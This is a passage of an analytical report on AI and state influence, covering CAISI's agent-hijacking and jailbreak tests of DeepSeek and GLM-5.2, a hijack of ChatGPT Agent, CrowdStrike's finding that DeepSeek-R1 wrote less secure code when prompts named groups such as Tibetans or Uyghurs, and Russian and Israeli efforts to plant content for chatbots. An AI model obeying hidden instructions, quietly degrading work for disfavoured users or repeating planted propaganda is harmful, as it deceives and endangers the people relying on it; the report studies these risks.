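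GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, is the most informative of the later cases. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested models as agents in a simulated office with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers hid instructions for four malicious tasks in each of these three places, using whichever of 31 public attacks had worked best against each model in a trial run. None of these attempts hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers then used an automated system that kept inventing new attacks. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as closed US models.

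CAISI gave the model 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, and it refused most of them both without a jailbreak and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it didn't refuse any of ten tasks that involved developing a working software exploit as an agent, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models did.

### Why a weakness isn't proof of intent

Anyone who knows the technique, including China's enemies, can control a model that is easy to hijack. A state that wanted secret control over foreign users would prefer a backdoor that only it could open. An easily hijacked model also endangers the many Chinese companies that use it. A more likely explanation for DeepSeek's results is that the company put less work into protecting its models from attacks than its US competitors did.

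Two other findings from CAISI support this reading. GLM-5.2 comes from a company under the same laws as DeepSeek, yet no public attack succeeded against it. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how CAISI's specialists also attacked a US product, ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. They combined two ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, and the attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The success rate can't be compared with DeepSeek's because it comes from a custom attack on one product, but nobody took it as a sign that OpenAI had sabotaged its own agent.

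The set-up also affects the comparison. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, the closed US models ran with their developers' extra safeguards, such as separate programs that screen for dangerous requests. The Chinese models ran without added safeguards, because a business that downloads them would probably run them that way. This is a fair test of what such a business would get, but a poorer test of how well each company trained its model. CAISI also warns that the results might differ on the developers' own services.

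DeepSeek has made a similar distinction. In a *Nature* article in September 2025, it rated the safety of R1 itself as moderate, roughly level with OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and claimed better results with its own risk-control system added. Otherwise, the developers have said little that answers these findings. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have said they regularly test their systems and update safeguards, according to Cybernews' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, which relays a Reuters review of deceptive behaviour by AI agents. Those three and Z.ai didn't respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

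### A US agency judging US firms' competitors

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the DeepSeek evaluation by claiming that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". In its AI Action Plan, the White House had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI also works closely with OpenAI, whose models it used for comparison. These are good reasons for someone else to repeat the tests, especially because several of CAISI's benchmarks are private.

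But the agency has also published results that favour Chinese companies. In 2025 it found that a US model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but by May 2026 it was reporting that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. If the agency only wanted to discredit the competition, it would have had little reason to publish either finding.

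Academic work agrees with CAISI on one related point. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) compared the security of code from two OpenAI models, Google's Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, and DeepSeek-V3.2, using prompts that had nothing to do with politics. DeepSeek's model scored lowest, producing secure code in 37 of 75 scenarios (49.3%).

Political pressure may affect what CAISI publishes more than it affects the numbers themselves. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results were delayed for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. In August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship. Khanna (2026) bases this claim on press reports, but CAISI's evaluations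 of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do lack such findings. CAISI's published evidence on official narratives therefore comes from models released in 2025, which their developers have since replaced.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known evidence for sabotage comes from CrowdStrike, a US company that sells cybersecurity products and so has a commercial interest in showing that AI tools are risky. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) describes how CrowdStrike researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 and several Western models to write computer programs. They first used plain requests, then added irrelevant details, such as that the program was for a group in Tibet.

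With plain requests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote code about as well as its competitors. By the figures usually quoted from CrowdStrike's test, about 19% of its programs had serious vulnerabilities. In the worst case, when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, this rose to about 27%, an increase of 8 percentage points, or a little over 40%. *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety* (Underhill, 2025) describes the increase as "nearly 50%". Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that Beijing has banned, also made the code worse.

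A Tibetan group that asked for 100 programs would get about 27 with serious flaws instead of 19. That is a real disadvantage, but most of the flawed programs would have been flawed anyway. The word "Tibet" is a far less reliable trigger than those in laboratory backdoors, which work almost every time.

The worst case may also exaggerate the effect. CrowdStrike used 30,250 prompts, covering 50 tasks in 121 wordings with five attempts at each, so each wording produced 250 programs. Even if the wording made no difference and the true rate was always 19%, the worst of the 121 would come out at about 25% by chance, assuming the programs were independent. Chance is a less convincing explanation for a pattern in which politically sensitive words in particular do badly.

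CrowdStrike had already made some results public in September 2025. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database, records that DeepSeek wrote worse code for some groups and refused to help others. According to the Washington Post's account of those results, 22.8% of programs for industrial control systems had flaws, rising to 42.1% when the request named the Islamic State as the user. DeepSeek also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong. Such refusals are open censorship, but insecure code can do harm without the user noticing.

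### Sabotage or side effect?

Hackers linked to China have long spied on Tibetan and Uyghur organisations, and flawed software would make that easier, so deliberate sabotage is conceivable. But in a passage quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, CrowdStrike's researchers call it "unlikely" that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. They think DeepSeek trained it to follow party values, and that it may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghur" with something bad, which then affected the code it wrote.

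The researchers compare this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly at one narrow task makes it behave badly at unrelated ones. In this case, training DeepSeek-R1 on how to handle political topics would have made its code worse. If they are right, the model has something like the "natural" trojans that the TrojAI teams found.

A model that has learned to treat some groups as bad might give all of them worse code, whether or not the Chinese government would benefit. The Islamic State result fits this explanation. Beijing has no special reason to sabotage the group's control systems, and Western developers also train their models not to help terrorists.

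Ordinary changes in wording can also affect the security of generated code. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) reports that models wrote more vulnerable code as prompts became less clear, complete and consistent. For *The Language of Security* (2026), researchers removed one grammatical component at a time from coding prompts, and some removals significantly changed how often open models wrote insecure code. An irrelevant remark about Tibet might therefore do some of its damage because it is a distraction. CrowdStrike's comparison with other models helps address this possibility, but a better control would add equally long, equally irrelevant remarks about a country such as Norway.

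Political wording also affects code security much less than some legitimate requests do. In the experiments for *Usability as a Weapon*, the share of secure code from DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 49.3% to 8.2% when the prompt included a request for a function that was easier to provide insecurely, and to 19.2% with vaguer requests, such as for simple code. OpenAI's and Google's models were vulnerable to the same kinds of requests.

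Several experiments could help to separate sabotage from a side effect:

| Experiment | Expected result if it is a side effect | Expected result if it is sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Name groups that many governments condemn, not only China's | Their code gets worse too | Mainly the code for China's targets gets worse |
| Examine the flaws | Many kinds of carelessness, and more programs that don't run | The same few exploitable flaws, in programs that otherwise work |
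| Retrain R1 to stop censoring, then repeat the test | The extra flaws largely disappear | Many of the extra flaws may remain |
| Give an untouched model censorship training that contains no code | Political words start to affect its code | Political words have no effect on its code |

The last experiment would be the most informative, because the researchers would know exactly what had gone into the model. If censorship training alone reproduced the effect, they would not need to suppose that anyone at DeepSeek had planned it. Testing a retrained R1 would take less work, because one already exists. In February 2025 the US company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version retrained to answer questions on subjects the original avoids. Researchers could run CrowdStrike's prompts on both versions, but the result would be harder to interpret, because the retraining might have overwritten a backdoor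 along with the censorship.

None of these experiments would show what DeepSeek's engineers were thinking, which would take evidence from inside the company.

No independent team appears to have published a replication of CrowdStrike's test, though anyone with enough computing power could attempt one because R1 is an open-weight model. A replication should also include newer Chinese models, because a side effect of one company's training in 2025 may not appear in another company's model, or even in DeepSeek's next one. For now, the result comes from a single test by a company with an interest in the subject. The test found a moderate link between political wording and insecure code in one model, and a side effect of training is the more plausible explanation.

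### Bans and what they are based on

The first restrictions on DeepSeek were mostly about users' data. Italy's data protection authority blocked the company's chatbot at the end of January 2025, after asking what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek's privacy policy stated that it kept data on servers in China. The authority rejected the company's claim that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads suspended in February and found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent. Downloads resumed in April after the company made changes. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google over unlawful data transfers to China.

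Taiwan and Australia also barred DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025, and the Czech Republic followed in July. They again worried mainly that sensitive information could reach the Chinese authorities, since China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies to assist them. China's foreign ministry replied in February 2025 that Beijing had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, and accused other countries of stretching the idea of national security for political ends.

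Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea all imposed their bans months before CAISI published its evaluation and CrowdStrike its test, so those findings can't have been the basis for the bans. A politician who now cites them in support of the early bans is giving a reason that the governments didn't have at the time.

Data transfer and model behaviour also need different rules. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers needn't send anything to China, so concerns about data transfer give little reason to ban this use. But the slant in the model's parameters and any vulnerability to hijacking remain wherever it runs. A buyer worried about hijacking can require every model to take the same test, which GLM-5.2 might pass and a US model might fail.

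Some US rules restrict AI based on the developer's nationality or identity instead. The defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year directs the Pentagon to keep AI from DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, off its systems, regardless of how a particular model performs in tests. Such a rule is simple to enforce and covers dangers that no test can find, but it treats secure and insecure models alike.

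One US procurement rule does concern political content. An executive order of July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It covers both American and foreign developers, but it is much narrower than China's rules because companies that don't sell to the government can ignore it. Officials still have to decide what counts as neutral, and developers that want federal contracts have a reason to train their models to fit that definition.

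## Have states tried to influence what AI models say?

A government can tell developers in its own country what their models may say. To influence a model built abroad, it has to influence the material that the developer or a search tool collects. Published documents describe plans to do this on behalf of Russia and of Israel. The best-known case is a network of Russian propaganda sites, but investigators have mostly had to infer its purpose from what the sites do.

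### The Pravda network

*Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, describes 193 connected websites. In autumn 2023 the agency began by examining one site aimed at France, pravda-fr.com, and found the others through shared servers, icons and page designs. The oldest group, of 147 sites, dates back to 2013 and carried mostly local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. Another 41 sites, aimed at Russian speakers in Ukraine, appeared in 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion. The five newest opened in June 2023 and addressed readers in Western countries that supported Ukraine.

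The sites republish posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and do no reporting of their own. Software copies the posts and translates them where necessary. The five Western sites published 152,464 articles this way in less than three months. The translation is crude. One French article, for example, called the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "the Column".

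The network then grew quickly. By early 2025 it had 140 subdomains for more than 83 countries and regions, with editions in languages such as Basque and Welsh, according to DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's digital research lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, put the output at more than 3.6 million articles a year. DW, the German broadcaster, attributes a matching figure of about 10,000 a day to the same group. But DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* gives 3.7 million as the total published so far, so the annual figure may be too high, although DFRLab's count leaves out many of the Ukrainian sites.

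VIGINUM traced the sites to TigerWeb, a web-development company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Archived pages showed TigerWeb's logo next to the words "development and technical support", along with an email address belonging to its head, Yevgeny Shevchenko. He had worked in 2015 and 2016 for an IT company under Crimea's Russian-backed government. The EU later sanctioned TigerWeb as the network's operator, according to the EU text reproduced in OpenSanctions' *Tigerweb*.

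Who ordered the work is less clear. In the second part of its report, VIGINUM suggested that TigerWeb might be a contractor for an unidentified client. It noted technical similarities with Inforos, a group of sites that the US government says is run by Russian military intelligence (the GRU). Both networks also added almost no new sites between the end of 2013 and the end of 2018. VIGINUM treated these similarities as grounds for a hypothesis but said it couldn't confirm a direct link.

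### Are the articles meant for machines?

In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project concluded that the network "appears to be set up to flood large-language models with pro-Kremlin content". Its report *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) introduced the group's term "LLM grooming" for publishing material in bulk so that language models learn it or retrieve it. The term implies that someone intends this result. A year later, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) called the intention "almost certain", although TigerWeb is not publicly known to have stated it.

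The most striking evidence is how few people read the sites. VIGINUM cites estimates from the analytics company Similarweb that the five Western sites had a total of about 154,000 visits in November 2023. They had been publishing some 50,000 articles a month that summer, and at that rate they averaged roughly three visits per new article. The French site's Telegram channel had 119 subscribers. Someone who mainly wanted human readers would have had good reason to fix the translations, or to publish fewer articles and promote them better.

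The network's material has also reached Wikipedia, which developers use for training and chatbots often consult. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. VIGINUM describes a case from December 2023, when a user cited two pravda-fr.com articles on a French page about naval operations in the Red Sea, the day after the page was created. The count doesn't show who added the other links, and an editor who found an article through a search engine could have added it in good faith. Wikipedia pages also cited propaganda outlets before chatbots were popular. Pages in several languages cited the Strategic Culture Foundation, a Moscow publication under US sanctions.

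Centrum.cz, a Czech news portal, reports that a German analysis published in 2026 came to the same conclusion as the American Sunlight Project, that the network's articles were primarily meant for chatbots. Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the public broadcaster NDR, studied hundreds of thousands of articles from the network's German edition, which had published more than 800,000 since June 2023. Telegram channels made up 80% of the sources. In NDR's own test, however, chatbots cited the network in answer to only two of 30 questions.

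According to the same account, the German edition published about 100 articles a day in June 2026, down more than 80% from its three-year average of over 700. An operator could have cut back for many reasons, including lack of money, and a chatbot that searches the web may need only a few fresh pages. But the drop is still hard to reconcile with a plan to flood training data, which was supposed to rely on volume.

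The network's history also counts against the idea that its operators built it for AI. The first sites appeared nine years before ChatGPT. Later ones often opened shortly before elections, and the US site opened on 4 November 2024, the day before the election. No developer could have trained a model on its articles before the vote, although a chatbot with a search function could have found them. The operators may have started targeting AI later, since they already had the software and the sites.

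Several ordinary motives would produce much the same behaviour:

- **Search ranking.** TigerWeb sells search-engine optimisation. VIGINUM found that pravda-fr.com didn't appear among the first results for broad searches such as "France Ukraine" but came top on Google for the odd phrase "leader palestine syndicate". Rare searches are easier to win because few other pages compete for them. A chatbot that searches the web would find the same page, so this technique works for both audiences and can't show which one the operator had in mind.
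- **Sanctions.** The EU restricts Russian state media such as RT. DFRLab thinks the network copies their articles to new addresses partly to get round such restrictions, which makes sense only if people are meant to read them.
- **Advertising.** TigerWeb's own website shared a Google advertising code with fourteen of the older news sites. Those sites may have started as a way to earn money, although the newer ones have too few visitors to earn much.
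- **Cheap automation.** On one day in November 2018, somebody registered 30 of the sites within a few minutes. Once the software exists, a Welsh edition costs almost nothing, and the operator doesn't need a special reason for publishing one that hardly anybody reads.
- **Satisfying a client.** A contractor can impress a client with millions of articles more easily than with changed opinions. This remains a guess for Pravda because nobody has published its accounts.

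These motives don't exclude an interest in AI, and the low readership makes such an interest more likely. But DFRLab can't justify its near-certainty from the behaviour alone.

### What John Mark Dougan said

Writers who think the network targets AI often quote John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer who lives in Moscow. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* cites NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites, for his remarks. In January 2025 Dougan told a conference of Russian officials that by "pushing these Russian narratives", "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Decoder quotes him as adding that the more diverse the information, the more it influences "the training and the future AI", so he was clearly talking about what models learn as well as what they look up.

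NewsGuard said the talk foreshadowed Pravda's strategy, but most of the network was already running by then. Dougan's known work was for a different operation. In November 2026 hackers published files from his computers, which the German newsroom CORRECTIV had already seen. Bernhard (2026), in *Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront* (roughly, "Your fight is on the information front"), reports that the files place Dougan in the Centre for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation run by Valery Korovin. The centre is behind Storm-1516, a campaign of fake news sites and doctored videos, and US and European authorities have linked it to the GRU. The files include a simulation of a program Dougan wrote to spread disinformation articles in bulk with the help of AI. CORRECTIV checked samples of the data, and one person confirmed sending Dougan an email that appears in it.

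The only suggested link between Dougan and Pravda's effect on AI is tentative. Centrum.cz reports that EK Stratcom Centre, a group of Russian exiles that advises Western governments, thinks he is "apparently" partly responsible. His remarks are therefore good evidence that a man inside one Russian operation wanted to change AI models, but weak evidence of what Shevchenko wanted. Dougan was also speaking to officials he had good reason to impress.

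### Plans to "train" chatbots

Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, British and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation, provide better evidence of Russian intent. Reporters at Delfi Estonia obtained the files and shared them with other newsrooms, according to VSquare, an investigative outlet. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg article based on a review of 73 of the documents, describes a plan called Project 2026. Under the plan, the agency would build imitation encyclopaedias, news outlets and fake think tanks to influence what people believe and what chatbots present as fact.

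The German part of the plan mentions AI most directly. A planning paper dated 15 January claims that 200,000 web pages already exist and sets monthly targets of editing 100 articles and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. Deutschlandfunk's *Russland will Propaganda über KI-Plattformen streuen* (2026) relays a similar account from the news site t-online, which described the project as a fake German Wikipedia meant to supply false information to services like ChatGPT. It mentions 500 new pages a month. The figures of 100 and 500 could both be right, since the first counts edits and the second counts new pages.

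The SDA can't literally train ChatGPT, because only the developer can change the model's parameters. "Train" may mean placing pages where chatbots will find them, or repeatedly showing articles to a chatbot in conversation. A monthly target fits retrieval manipulation better than poisoning, which takes effect only after the developer's next training run.

Baker and Bengani give good reasons to think the documents are genuine, although most lack the agency's logo and could have been forged. European officials and researchers recognised the style from earlier SDA leaks. Bloomberg also checked historical internet records and confirmed that all 42 websites shown in screenshots of the operation's publishing system had existed. Nearly all had used a single Russian internet address, which also appears in the files. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, also assumes that the leak is genuine,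 according to osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*.

The agency's link to the Kremlin is strong, but the evidence linking the Kremlin to this particular plan is weaker. In the chats, Sofia Zakharova, an official in the Russian presidential administration, discusses funding and approvals. *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, published by the newsletter gnidaproject, concludes that the chats were very likely captured from her account. In July 2024 she wrote that she was waiting for a go-ahead from "SVK", probably Sergei Kiriyenko, the Kremlin's first deputy chief of staff. But her message concerned unspecified applications, and none of the reporting quotes an approval of the plan to train AI platforms.

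How much the SDA has built is also unclear. The German paper doesn't name the agency's websites, so outsiders can't easily check the claim of 200,000 pages. The agency also has an interest in reporting large numbers. In one case study, it claimed 86 million views for an invented story about the Ukrainian president's mother, 10 million of them from posts by its own contractors.

There is firmer evidence from Armenia that somebody acted on such plans. An SDA proposal from April 2026 called for a copy of Wikipedia, hosted in Turkey to hide its origin, with invented crimes added to a leading politician's page. Bloomberg found three sites, all created in January, with Armenian material copied from the Russian Wikipedia. The company that hosted one of them had an office in Turkey. The hosting provider suspended the sites on 9 June, two days after Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, the Kremlin's main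 target, easily won an election.

Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, told Bloomberg that copies of Wikipedia rarely last because they don't have enough editors to keep them up to date. That matters less if a copy is aimed at chatbots, which may not detect that a page is out of date. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, is most concerned about smaller languages, for which developers may have too few specialists to spot a manipulative source.

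### Israel's contract

The clearest written commitment to influence chatbots comes from a firm working for Israel, a US ally. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and disclose their contracts. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the firm, Clock Tower X, registered on 18 September 2025. Brad Parscale, who ran the digital side of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, leads the firm, and Israel's foreign ministry hired it through the advertising group Havas.

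The contract was worth $6 million through the end of 2025. Much of the work was conventional. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, reports that at least 80% of the content had to suit young audiences on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, with a goal of 50 million impressions a month. But the firm also agreed to deploy "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

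The phrase is clumsy, but it is almost certainly a promise to affect how chatbots present a subject. It doesn't specify whether the websites should enter training data or turn up in searches. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reports that the contract also covers monthly search-engine optimisation, which makes searches the more likely route.

The work went ahead and continued beyond the original term. Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026) found that a December update raised the contract's value to $9 million. Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* counted roughly 100 filings by the firm, and the FARA register shows it was still submitting material for Israel in August 2026. None of these figures shows how much of the money was spent on influencing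 AI.

The filings contain copies of the websites. In February 2026 Clock Tower X (2026) submitted an article from the site Allyvia arguing for a US-owned nuclear facility in Israel. A June filing includes material from Cognitura, which Clock Tower X presents as a "research and education platform". The site has sections on the psychology of radicalisation and on Israel and global security. After the United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran, the firm published hundreds of pages of articles on such sites.

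The Washington Examiner notes that the sites look independent at first glance, but that each carries a statement that Clock Tower X runs it "on behalf of the State of Israel". The SDA, by contrast, planned to hide behind a Turkish host. The statement helps a person who reads the whole page, but may not reach someone who gets the same argument from a chatbot's summary.

### How strong is the evidence of intent?

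The Chinese cases are harder to interpret. DFRLab found pages from both Pravda and Glassbridge in Common Crawl. Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of firms that run inauthentic news sites with pro-Beijing content. The finding shows that these pages could reach a model, but not why anyone wrote them. The motives of the pro-China Wikipedia editors whom Hershkovitz cites are just as uncertain.

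The table ranks the cases by how directly they show an intention to influence AI and separately lists what connects each case to a state.

| Case | Evidence of an intention to influence AI | Connection to a state |
|---|---|---|
| Clock Tower X | Contract disclosed under US law | The filings name Israel as the client |
| Social Design Agency | Leaked plan, probably genuine | Kremlin officials oversee the agency's work, but no approval of this plan is public |
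| Dougan | His own public remarks | Hacked files place him in a centre that authorities link to the GRU |
| Pravda network | Inference from low readership, volume and spread | The operator is known, the client is not |
| Glassbridge | Presence in a web crawl only | Content favours Beijing |

The contract for Israel is enough to show an attempt by a state. The SDA's plan probably counts as one too, given the agency's record of working for the Kremlin. In both cases, the contractors added chatbots to a larger package of websites, search optimisation and social media, so the states could try this method without giving up their usual, easier forms of propaganda. Neither plan, as published, involves a backdoor or access to a developer's systems.

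## How often do chatbots repeat state propaganda, and why?

Researchers measure how often chatbots repeat state propaganda by running audits, putting a set of questions to several chatbots and classifying the answers. The published rates range from 5% to about 70%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers asked and what they counted.

### Five audits

In March 2025, NewsGuard published the first widely quoted figure, reporting that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*).

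University researchers in Britain and Switzerland then ran a smaller test and published their questions (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*). They put 13 questions to four chatbots on one day in April 2025, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in each of two cities, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site.

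The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, examined the sources chatbots cite rather than the claims they make. It ran 300 queries about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Nearly 18% of the answers cited a source attributable to the Russian state, such as the broadcaster RT or a site tied to an intelligence agency (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*).

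The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that assesses news sites, reported the highest figures in October 2026. For GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), researchers asked two models about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. About 70% of the answers repeated a contested or false claim.

The largest audit comes from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, a research centre that NATO accredits but doesn't command. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election and counted how often an answer cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences.

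| Audit | Systems and languages | Choice of questions | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Ten leading AI tools | False claims from the Pravda network | Answers that repeated a claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, in English | 13 questions on Kremlin claims, ten of them about obscure details | Answers that supported a claim; answers that linked to Pravda | 5%; 8% |
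| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish | Five topics, each with a neutral, a biased and a malicious question | Answers that cited Russian state-attributed sources | 18% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Answers that repeated a claim; answers that presented it as true | 70% and 71%; about 20% and 34% |
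| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews, in Latvian, Russian and English | Questions about an election | Answers that cited hostile-state sources | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

### Citing, repeating and endorsing

An answer cites a source when it names or links to that source. It repeats a claim when it includes the claim in any form, and endorses the claim when it presents the claim as true. A chatbot can cite the Russian foreign ministry for the ministry's own position, repeat a rumour to debunk it, or endorse a falsehood without citing any source.

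One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian town of Volnoye. Russian state-aligned sites said that it had, and GDI says it hadn't. One of Mistral's answers endorsed the claim, beginning "Yes, as of August 2026, Russia has taken control" and adding no warning. Claude's answer repeated the claim without endorsing it. It said that the claim came only from the Russian defence ministry and that a search had found no independent confirmation.

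GDI collected 128 answers from each model on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and presented it as true in 28% of those cases. Mistral repeated it in 71% and presented it as true in 48% of those. The share of all answers that endorsed a claim is therefore

share that repeated the claim × share of those that presented it as true

or 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20% for Claude and 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34% for Mistral. Someone who wanted an alarming headline could use 70% for Claude, and someone who wanted a calmer one could use 20%, from the same answers. Claude also flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, compared with 20% for Mistral.

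Alyukov and colleagues argue that NewsGuard's 33% figure includes claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation as well as claims it had simply repeated. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its rules for classifying answers. Without these, outsiders can't work out how many of the answers would have misled anyone.

In their own data, citing Pravda and endorsing a false claim rarely went together. Of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda, only four used the link to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to a disinformation campaign, although about a third treated Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, 17 did not link to Pravda. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 and never linked to Pravda.

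An audit that counts only citations would miss those answers. GDI had a similar difficulty with Claude, which searched the web in two ways. One of them produced no citations, so the researchers had to read the text of each answer to find out which sources it drew on.

### What the researchers asked

Three of the 13 questions in the study by Alyukov and colleagues were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. None of the 96 answers to these linked to Pravda, so the study would have reported 0% if it had used only questions of this kind. The other ten questions were about obscure details, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. All 34 links to Pravda came from the 320 answers to these ten questions, a rate of about 11%.

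The user's attitude also matters. ISD wrote a neutral, a biased and a malicious question on each topic. On military recruitment, the neutral question asked whether Ukraine was having trouble finding soldiers, and the biased one asked when Ukraine would surrender. In the malicious one, a supposed journalist asked for examples of men being grabbed off the street. Across all topics, 11% of answers to neutral questions cited Russian state-attributed sources, compared with 18% for biased questions and 24% for malicious ones. The overall figure of 18% is the average of the three, so it would describe real users only if a third of their questions were malicious.

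Question wording had a comparable effect in the NATO centre's study. According to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*, 80% of answers cited a hostile-state source when researchers asked about discrimination against Latvia's Russian speakers, compared with 56.7% when they asked neutrally about minority-language rights.

GDI's figures come from a stress test. They indicate how chatbots respond when a user asks about something that only Kremlin-aligned sites cover, but not how often users ask such questions. Suppose that one question in 200 about the war is of this kind and that a chatbot endorses the false claim 34% of the time. Then 0.17% of its answers about the war would contain such a falsehood. The real share of such questions is unknown, which is why Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to publish aggregated data on what people ask.

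The same question can also produce different answers. When GDI asked Mistral the Volnoye question eight times, some answers didn't repeat the claim, some repeated it with a warning, some attributed it to the ministry without comment, and some stated it as fact. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports an answer from Google's Gemini about Ukraine using dead soldiers' bodies in meat products. A single answer like this shows that a chatbot can go badly wrong, but not how often it does.

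The ranking of chatbots also changes from audit to audit. In September 2025 the Baltic investigative outlet Re:Baltica asked five chatbots four questions containing Kremlin messages, and its *Experiment* (2025) rated Gemini the best and Grok the worst. ISD also found the fewest state-attributed sources in Gemini's answers. But Gemini gave the most false answers in the study by Alyukov and colleagues. It also had the worst result of the four systems the NATO centre tested, citing hostile-state sources in 57.5% of its Russian-language answers about Latvia, compared with 41.4% for Claude, 20% for Google AI Overviews and 16.8% for OpenAI Search. The audits tested different versions of the products with different questions in different languages, so the ranking from any one audit is a poor long-term guide to choosing a chatbot.

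### Data voids as an explanation

A data void is a topic on which reliable sources say little, so searches return whatever else exists. The idea comes from research on search engines, but it also applies to any chatbot that looks things up, because the chatbot builds its answer from the pages it finds. If a made-up story about a laboratory in Armenia appears only on Pravda sites, a search for its details will return those sites, since serious newspapers are unlikely to have reported that the laboratory doesn't exist.

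Alyukov and colleagues compared this explanation with LLM grooming. They reasoned that successful grooming would make Pravda links appear in answers to all kinds of questions, while data voids would produce them only for obscure ones. Their results fit the data void explanation. Copilot linked to Pravda in 28 of its 104 answers and Grok in six, while ChatGPT and Gemini never did. If Pravda had shaped the web as a whole, all four should have shown some effect, so how Copilot chooses sources probably matters a good deal.

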